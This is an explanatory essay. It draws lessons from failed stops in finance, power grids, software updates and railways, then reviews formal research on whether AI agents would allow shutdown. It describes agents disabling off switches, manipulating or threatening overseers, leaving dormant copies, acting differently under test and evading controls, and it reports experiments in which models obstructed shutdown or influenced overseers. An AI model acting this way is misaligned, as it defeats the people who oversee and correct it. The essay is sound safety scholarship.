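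Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had no automatic stop when its software failed on 1 August 2012. A botched installation had reactivated a defective function in the program that sent orders to exchanges. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that the program sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

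Knight should have found the problem easily, because an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk monitoring tool could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its financial limits, so orders kept going out while the technical staff looked for the fault. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, and stopping first and diagnosing later would have been much cheaper, but the firm lacked adequate written procedures for such an incident.

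### Side effects of market halts

Automatic pauses also made the Flash Crash worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check for bad data. Each pause was sensible on its own, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. MarketWatch reports trades at a penny and at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

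The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares when other exchanges did not. The regulators' early hypothesis was that this had worsened the disruption, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. A slowdown on one exchange does little to calm a market if sellers can go to another. The SEC therefore approved a rule that June requiring every US exchange to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

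Halts can also speed up the trading they are supposed to calm. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which pushes the price to the limit sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) looked for it in detailed trading data from Taiwan, where the exchange limited how far a share's price could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit.

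In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market reached both limits on the rule's first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so it is hard to say how much of the selling the rule caused. But the two limits were very close together, and anyone still holding shares after the pause had an obvious reason to sell before the market closed for the day.

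### The 2003 blackout

Relays protect power grids by measuring the current and voltage on a line and disconnecting it within a fraction of a second if they detect a fault. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), relays both spread the blackout and contained it.

The alarm system of an Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, failed at 14:14. Starting at 15:05, the company lost three major lines after they touched untrimmed trees. According to the control centre's logs, one of its operators learned of the alarm failure only at 15:45. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected a fourth line, Sammis-Star. The line had no fault, but it was carrying so much power at such a low voltage that the relay could not distinguish the load from a distant fault. The power moved onto other lines, and their relays disconnected them for the same reason. Within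 seven minutes the blackout had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area with 50 million people.

Operators had an hour to act before the Sammis-Star line tripped and no realistic chance afterwards. The Task Force estimated that shedding 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that hour, about 2.4 per cent of the demand that eventually lost power, might have prevented the cascade. Slower relays might also have helped. With them, the overloaded lines could have stayed in service for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut off some customers.

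Relays also stopped the spread when some on long lines in Pennsylvania tripped quickly and separated the failing part of the grid from the rest. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generators and automatically shed demand in stages. North American grids run at 60 hertz, and their frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. In much of the Northeast, automatic shedding disconnected a first block of customers at 59.3 hertz and more as the frequency fell further. The last step came just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which generators disconnect to avoid damage.

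Demand-shedding works only if the generators stay connected long enough. Many had more cautious settings and shut down before it could restore the balance, leaving their areas with even less power. The relays mostly worked as their owners had set them, but nobody had coordinated the settings across the region. Loosening all of them would have been a mistake, because a generator that disconnects in time is undamaged and can help restore the grid. Even so, parts of the United States waited four days for power.

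### When the danger outlasts the stop

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update was released at 04:09 UTC and withdrawn at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites a Microsoft estimate that about 8.5 million machines received the update in those 78 minutes and crashed. Hospitals and airlines were among the organisations affected. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but it didn't repair those that were already crashing and restarting repeatedly, many of which someone had to fix by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the company's software was back online on 29 July.

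CrowdStrike released new program code in stages but had sent this kind of update to everyone at once, because such updates were meant to respond quickly to new threats. The company now sends them to small groups first and checks for crashes before going further. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the affected machines, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An emergency stop for AI agents would also have to reach every machine quickly, but a faulty stop command would spread just as fast, so operators would need to test it in advance.

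A nuclear reactor remains dangerous after it shuts down. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material already in the fuel keeps producing heat. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown and still about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that means roughly 200 megawatts at first and 15 the next day. The running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when the earthquake struck in March 2011. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and three cores melted.

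The order of the steps in a shutdown matters too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that cutting the power to a chemical plant or closing a valve in the middle of a reaction can cause the explosion or leak that the operators want to prevent. Engineers therefore work out a shutdown sequence in advance and back it up with several layers of protection, from alarms and automatic shutdown to relief valves and physical containment. Plants are commonly designed to move towards a safe state if they lose power or a control signal.

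A stationary train can endanger the train behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a train that stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Modern passenger alarms alert the driver rather than automatically stopping the train between stations, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

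A stopped train may also start moving again if shutting it down disables its brakes. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. Firefighters called to a fire in the locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed. This cut off the air supply to the brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules about securing unattended trains. The operator of an AI system could make a similar mistake by halting an agent that was also running a safeguard, such as a process that locks out intruders.

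### When nobody presses the button

An escalator has one of the simplest stop controls, a marked button that anyone may press. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The time to a stop therefore varied widely with the same machine and button, though two incidents are too few to establish that the campaign made the difference.

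Trained staff also miss signals. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, warned of high pressure. The operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers. More alarms would not have helped much, because the operators already had an innocent explanation for them. Staff at a company whose AI agents often set off harmless alerts could easily get used to explaining away alerts in the same way.

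### Are such failures normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack for correcting mistakes. Small faults in such systems will sometimes combine into a disaster before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem because they add complexity.

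In the CrowdStrike failure, for example, the update required the software to read a 21st input when it had only 20. This mismatch had been in the software for months and had passed several rounds of tests, because every earlier update accepted any value for the missing input. The 2003 relays also support Perrow's point about safety devices.

Perrow's best-known critics studied organisations that seemed to refute him. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin observed aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and a willingness to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found so many near misses that he sided largely with Perrow.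 Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that complexity and coupling are too poorly defined to measure, and that the theory explains only a small class of accidents. Knight Capital's failure supports Hopkins, because its staff had 97 warnings and a theory of unforeseeable interactions is hardly needed to explain it.

Perez applies Perrow's conclusion to AI agents and argues that regulators should prepare for failed attempts to halt an agent. That advice is sound even if Perrow was wrong that accidents are inevitable. The organisations his critics admired had practised the same operations for years with stable equipment, while companies replace their AI models every few months.

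### Which lessons carry over to AI

Automatic triggers work best when an easily measured quantity tracks the danger. Grid engineers can tell from frequency alone whether supply matches demand. An AI operator can count instances, spending or messages per minute, but an agent can do serious harm without raising any of them. Companies would also need to coordinate their limits. If every supplier's ordering agent paused at its own threshold, a hospital could lose all its suppliers at once, much as sellers of some shares lost their buyers in 2010.

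Gruetzemacher argues for using circuit breakers on accidents because an accidental process ends once something breaks the links that sustain it, and the Flash Crash supports his argument. He warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies that restart when the containment ends. Perez similarly contrasts a train, which resists stopping only through its momentum, with a capable agent, which can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act against it.

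Much of safety engineering assumes that the machine can't deliberately evade its safeguards. Grid operators can publish the 59.3 hertz threshold because electricity can't adjust its own frequency to stay just above it. They can test a relay many times and expect it to work the same way in an emergency, but an AI agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Fail-safe design also offers less protection if the system can restore the signal whose loss should have shut it down.

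These industries have some experience with human opponents who understand the stop mechanism. Traders who sell before a halt are reacting to the mechanism itself. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A mechanical relief valve would still have worked, since it opens under pressure whatever the software does. Perez similarly concludes that a stop for AI must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. A spending limit enforced by the agent's bank would come closer to meeting this requirement than one written in the agent's own instructions.

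## Formal theory: when would an agent let itself be switched off?

Researchers have tried to determine by proof whether a system that plans would resist being switched off. They define an agent precisely and then derive what it would do with an off switch. In this work, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second, so the results don't depend on whether a machine can want anything.

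### Why most goals favour staying on

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, because an agent can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarized the agent's reason to avoid shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

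Suppose an agent has ten days to translate an archive at 1,000 pages a day, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its operators will shut it down after five. If it leaves the switch alone, it will translate 7,500 pages on average. If it spends a day disabling the switch, it will translate 9,000. An agent whose only goal is to translate as many pages as possible does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 20 per cent, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

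The result changes if the agent also values something else. If it counted defying its operators as equal to losing 3,000 pages, it would leave the switch alone until the chance of a shutdown passed 80 per cent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the general point that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for people's wishes. The argument that an agent would resist shutdown therefore requires a premise about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them.

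Several theorems aim to show that resistance to shutdown would be common, not just possible. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a situation unlike any in its training. One action shuts it down, and others lead to states it can return to repeatedly. Suppose the goal it learned gives shutdown a reward of 5 and one of those states a reward of 3. Swapping the two numbers produces another goal that fits the training equally well, because the agent never visited either state in training. Under the swapped goal, a sufficiently patient agent stays on, since it can collect the 5 many times. With nine such states, every goal that favours shutdown has nine swapped versions that do not. If training is equally likely to produce the original goal or any of its swapped versions, the agent shuts down at most one time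 in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it would mean that an agent trained not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino snake, having never seen one. Real models generalise much better. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), objects on similar grounds to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can learn little about how an agent will behave under its actual values from how it would behave under most rearrangements of them. These objections seem right. The theorems show that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown in a new situation, but they don't provide a usable probability that it will resist.

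### Corrigibility and utility indifference

An agent that obeys every shutdown order may still be hard to stop, because it could talk its operators out of giving one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and sets four conditions. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems.

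The later mathematical model in *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents have shut down. The freight company's delivery agent, for example, could obey a shutdown order at once while 63 copies of it kept running. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a strict standard called shutdown instructability. The agent must always shut down on request, shutting down must never be harmful, and the agent must ensure that people make the request whenever continuing would do more harm than good. To meet that last requirement, an agent would almost certainly have to keep its operators well informed.

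The best-known attempt to design an agent that would let itself be switched off predates the term "corrigibility". *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person ready to set off explosives that would destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI can first take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

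A fixed reward for being shut down won't achieve this. If the agent's work is worth 10 to it and shutdown pays 8, it gains by protecting itself from the button. If shutdown pays 12, it gains by getting someone to press it. The designer therefore adds a compensation, $\theta$, that adjusts itself:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

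$$\theta = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

Here $U_N$ scores the agent's normal work, $U_S$ scores how well it shuts down, and $E$ is the expected value. The compensation exactly offsets what the agent expects to lose, so its expected score is $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ however likely a press is. The agent therefore gains nothing just by changing that likelihood.

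The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for such a switch: the agent should not want to prevent a press, should not want to cause one, and should want to keep the switch working. The formula does not meet the third. If the wire to the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's expected score from 10 to 9, the agent leaves it broken. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that agents of this kind act as if they were certain that nobody will ever shut them down, so they will start a ten-year project the day before a planned shutdown.

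Soares and colleagues found another fault, which they called managing the news. Suppose the agent runs a drug trial that scores 20 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with even odds, so its expected score is 10. If the agent arranges in advance for someone to press the button whenever the trial fails, the button stays unpressed only after successes, so $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ rises to 20 and the compensation rises with it. This doubles the agent's expected score without making the drug more likely to work, and its operators no longer decide when it stops.

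Holtman's design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) builds on the same idea and adds a penalty that encourages the agent to keep its shutdown mechanism working. It meets six formal conditions for corrigibility if the builders take some physical precautions and the agent's surroundings are not actively hostile to the shutdown. Even then, the agent may lobby people for other reasons. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests that patching a single reward function can't work in general. It proves that no single reward function satisfies every corrigibility criterion in all environments where an agent can rewrite its own reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn. The proof doesn't rule out a design that works in some of these environments, which may be enough if the builders can keep the agent away from the others.

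In *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called even this simple version of the problem "wide-open". Three of *Corrigibility*'s four authors worked there. Perez reviewed about 130 sources for his 2026 article and found real progress on resistance to shutdown since then, but no robust solution.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A warehouse robot, for example, might learn by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring. Sorting boxes indoors brings a reward of 6. Going outside to load a lorry brings 10, but half the time an operator sends the robot back before it can load anything, and it gets nothing.

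What the robot learns depends on how its algorithm values the step of going outside. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, use these formulas:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a)$$

In both, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation the robot reaches, $Q$ is its current estimate of what an action there is worth, and $\gamma$ (taken as 1 here) discounts later rewards. Sarsa uses $a'$, the action the robot actually took next, even if the operator forced it. It therefore values going outside at 5, the average of 10 and 0, and the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot got to take it, so the value stays at 10 and the robot keeps going outside despite the interruptions.

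Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually settles on. Q-learning has this property as long as the learner still gets enough chances to try every action, and a modified Sarsa has it too. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists safe interruptibility as one of only three proposals for shutdownable agents that researchers have tested experimentally.

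This property only prevents the agent from learning a bias against interruptions. It doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the button working, and it doesn't cover an agent that can work out what the button does and plan around it. Developers also commonly train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did. If operators often interrupted a certain kind of task in training and the model received no reward for it, the model could learn to avoid whatever usually preceded the interruption.

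### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about a person's interests could give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose only goal is to serve a person's interests, which the person knows better than it does. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

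Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The off switch is useful to the robot because it lets the person stop a bad action that the robot doesn't know is bad.

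If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate $e$, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-20) = 6 - 14e$$

which is still better than switching off as long as $e$ is below about 0.43. But the margin depends on how uncertain the robot is. If it puts the probability of +10 at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5$e$, so it defers only if the person errs less than about 9.5 per cent of the time.

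| Robot's probability of +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an error-free person | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than one time in fifty. That does the person no harm if the robot's confidence is justified. The danger is that a confident robot will also fail to defer when it is mistaken, which is when people most want an off switch. Suppose it puts the probability at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. It will act, with a true expected value of −2, when deferring would have been worth 5.3.

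Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. If the machine's model of what the person might want leaves out what they actually want, no amount of evidence will correct it, and the machine may ignore a shutdown command. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work after every other assurance has failed, so it should not depend on the machine having understood people correctly. The game also assumes that the machine's only goal is to serve the person, and guaranteeing that is a large part of the problem developers haven't solved.

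### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked more generally which properties would lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button, whatever its goals. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press.

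The first theorem has six conditions. A "lottery" here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each.

| Condition | In plain words | Could an agent that breaks it be useful and safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer | Perhaps; agents with utility indifference break it, but have the faults described above |
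| Backward induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account | Hardly useful, since it could not think one step ahead |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It cares what happens, but not whether it interfered with the button | Partly, by training in an aversion |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between lotteries it ranks equally makes no difference to it | Hard to see how this would make it safe |
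| Transitivity | If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C | Hard to see how this would make it safe |
| Better chances | It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | Hardly useful, since it could not act sensibly under uncertainty |

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the other outcome. The intuition behind the proof is that interfering makes the agent's preferred outcome more likely, and the conditions include no reason not to interfere.

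An agent could avoid both kinds of interference if it had no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences would rarely lack one. Complete preferences mean that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer within each kind of run. If its preferences are also complete and transitive and don't depend on the other options, it can rank at most six of those pairs as equal. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to interfere.

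Interfering with a shutdown usually requires some sacrifice, which might deter an agent. The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and finding nothing before a shutdown is no better for it than shutting down sooner. Then it will give up 50 facts in the first period to prevent a shutdown in the second. An impatient agent would give up less, but it is of little use for long projects.

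The obvious remedy is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, so that the third condition in the table no longer holds. Thornley thinks this can only be part of a solution, because developers can't tell what the agent has learned. It might learn a general aversion to interfering, or an aversion only to the methods that the trainers thought to penalise, which would leave out decoy buttons, threats and misleading arguments. The aversion might also be too weak, as in the translation example, where a penalty worth 3,000 pages failed to deter interference once a shutdown became likely enough.

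Together, the theorems imply that to be sure an agent won't interfere, its developers must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley found no condition that an agent could clearly violate while being both safe and useful, but thought completeness deserved a closer look.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's proposal, published in 2025, is to train agents with incomplete preferences: they have preferences between courses of events of the same length, but none between courses of different lengths, where length means the time until shutdown. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A paperclip-making agent with POST would prefer five clips to four if both runs last an hour. It would have no preference between four clips in an hour and nine in two hours, and would choose between them at random.

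Random choice sounds dangerous, because an agent that tossed a coin over whether to resist shutdown would resist half the time. Thornley answers that real choices are never that clean. A competent agent never treats any time of shutdown as strictly impossible, so resisting and allowing shutdown both lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities. Consider two options for the paperclip agent, where resisting costs one clip:

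| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (90% likely) | 3 clips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (10% likely) | 2 clips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected clips will resist shutdown. A POST agent compares the options one column at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more clip in each column, and it places no value on making late shutdown more likely, so it always allows shutdown. Thornley proves that this follows from POST and some further conditions, chiefly that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Similarly, a customer with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel wouldn't pay to have it rigged.

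With a few more assumptions, the agent obeys a rule Thornley calls Neutrality+. It calculates each option's expected value for each possible run length and adds these values up, ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do will change when they die. The agent can still invest, just as such a person could still save for retirement. If it is offered $1 now or $3 in the next period, the first option scores 1 for a short run and 1 for a long one, for a total of 2. The second scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent waits.

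The same rule makes the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running in the next period. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99 per cent likely. Honest work has an expected value of about $100 and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because it gets more that way whether it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) or keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, after which they can retrain it to value honesty. This reply is reasonable if the first theft is small, but less so if one reckless act could do irreversible damage.

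Thornley concedes other exceptions. A POST agent might block its shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a factory on it, so operators would need several independent ways to stop it. It can also build a machine in advance that resists shutdown under certain conditions. Thornley expects this to be rare because it uses resources and the agent has no reason to spend more on hiding it. The agent might also build other agents that lack its neutrality, although exact copies of itself would also be neutral.

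To test the training method, Cullen and colleagues put simple agents in small grids where they collected coins and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The agents played the same grid 32 times with no memory of earlier rounds, and earned less each time they repeated a run length, meaning the time before shutdown. With two lengths available, an agent that always chose the same one would earn only about a fifth of the full reward by the last round. On grids they had not seen before, agents trained this way scored about 0.75 for neutrality, a measure of how evenly they vary their run lengths, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The agents trained with the new method collected 74 per cent of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the conventionally trained agents.

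The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 new scenarios, it pressed the delay button 436 times and always took the best coin available for the length it had chosen. Without this training, the model pressed the button every time.

In a further test, Cullen and colleagues gave the model 100 prompts in which it could earn more in expectation by influencing a human overseer. The conventionally trained version chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the POST-trained version 47 per cent. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have done so, because keeping oversight intact yielded more for any given length. The 47 per cent rate is close to chance, so the model may simply have learned to randomise between two options. The crucial step in Thornley's argument is that POST training leads to Neutrality+,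 and Cullen and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Seeking shutdown and ranking obedience first

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. Its operators would let it reach that goal only after it had done useful work. If it became capable enough to escape their control, it would shut itself down. The goal would therefore act as a tripwire, stopping the agent without anyone having to detect the escape or decide how to respond.

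*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* points out the obvious drawback that an agent able to shut itself down immediately will do no work. Soares and colleagues raised a more serious one. If its operators control the button, the agent has a reason to manipulate them into pressing it, and threatening damage might be the quickest way. Goldstein and Robinson consider this manageable. An agent that threatens people in order to be shut down is at least easy to satisfy, though it might do some of the damage first to make the threat credible. How developers worded the goal would also matter, because an agent that valued staying off would have a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it.

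Another approach is to make obedience outrank everything else. Benavoli and colleagues argue for this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). They treat shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, the setting behind the off-switch game. In this case, the person's message to the machine also carries a command to shut down or continue, and the machine can block the command or cause its own shutdown. They require its preferences about the task and about shutdown to be independent of each other. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another, much as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. An agent that ranked obedience above its task in this way would not disable its switch for any number of translated pages, which removes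 the worry that its aversion to doing so might be too weak.

However, giving obedience to shutdown orders strict priority causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an order would outweigh the whole task, so the agent might spend all its time checking that its shutdown button works. Designers could tell it to ignore very small probabilities, but they would then have to choose a threshold, and the agent could still take harmful risks just below it. Developers would also still have to instil this priority reliably in a model whose inner workings they don't fully understand.

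### Do the arguments reach catastrophe?

Thorstad mainly criticizes what people infer from these results. Writers who think AI could destroy humanity often use the shutdown problem to answer the objection that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. That answer requires showing that agents would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe and people have asked them to stop, not just that some agents resist in some situations. Thorstad argues that none of the standard arguments establishes this without substantial further premises.

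The argument from instrumental convergence assumes that an agent could still achieve its goals after a catastrophe, which is untrue of many goals. An agent that wants to increase a company's sales, for example, has little to gain from a world without customers. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues, some models obstructed a planned shutdown, but these experiments are too few and involve too little harm to support a conclusion about catastrophes. Thorstad still accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene.

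Thorstad objects that in the basic setting of Thornley's theorem, nobody has asked the agent to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone and still drop it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, which gives an agent that cares at all about human preferences a reason to stop. Such an agent would also care whether it had defied an order, so it would violate Thornley's condition of indifference to button manipulation. Thornley argues that full alignment, in which an agent always does what people want, is hard to achieve. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still care enough to avoid causing a catastrophe after a clear warning.

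Thorstad also objects that the proposed solutions impose a high safety tax, using POST as the example. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent presses the button. A perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3, a loss of 25 per cent. If the second coin is worth 200, the neutral agent still presses the button only half the time and loses almost half the value. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he'll be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

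Thornley anticipated this comparison. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no such preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality but not the complaint about lost usefulness, because the agent's owner does care whether it finishes the job. The coin example may exaggerate the loss, since an agent that followed Neutrality+ would not toss a coin in real deployments. But the theft example shows that such an agent can still give up about 97 per cent of the expected value. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

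A defender of the theorems can also question how much a request would achieve. Thorstad's agent stops because it trusts the warning and cares about the people who give it. Carey's objection to the off-switch game applies here too, because an agent that is badly mistaken about what people want may misinterpret the warning. Thornley intends POST as a backstop for that situation, so it makes little sense to judge it by assuming the agent already cares about human preferences. Whether the backstop is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely that situation is, which these theorems cannot establish.

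Thorstad's critique matters less for runaway events in general than for extinction. An agent that kept sending fraudulent invoices for a few hours after an order to stop would cause a serious incident without threatening humanity. Its goals could easily survive the damage, and it might not treat the order as urgent. Thorstad limits the critique to existential catastrophe and does not rule out this kind of resistance.

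### What the theorems assume about agents

The theorems apply to agents that know they can be shut down, can influence whether it happens, and look ahead. Many AI systems lack one of these traits. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which can't resist shutdown because it has no information about its operators or their switch. By contrast, a language model with access to a company's computers has been trained on a great deal of text about shutting down AI systems, and its tools may let it reach the relevant controls.

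Language models may not have the stable preferences that the theorems require. A model may choose differently when someone rewords a question or adds an irrelevant option, which would break option set independence. It may also give different answers to the same question, because most systems pick each word partly at random. On the behavioural definition, such a model has no preference between those answers, but a small change in the prompt might remove the variation. Researchers need to observe the same model across many situations before they can attribute any pattern of preferences to it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers one way to do this by turning recordings of ordinary agent runs into shutdown tests.

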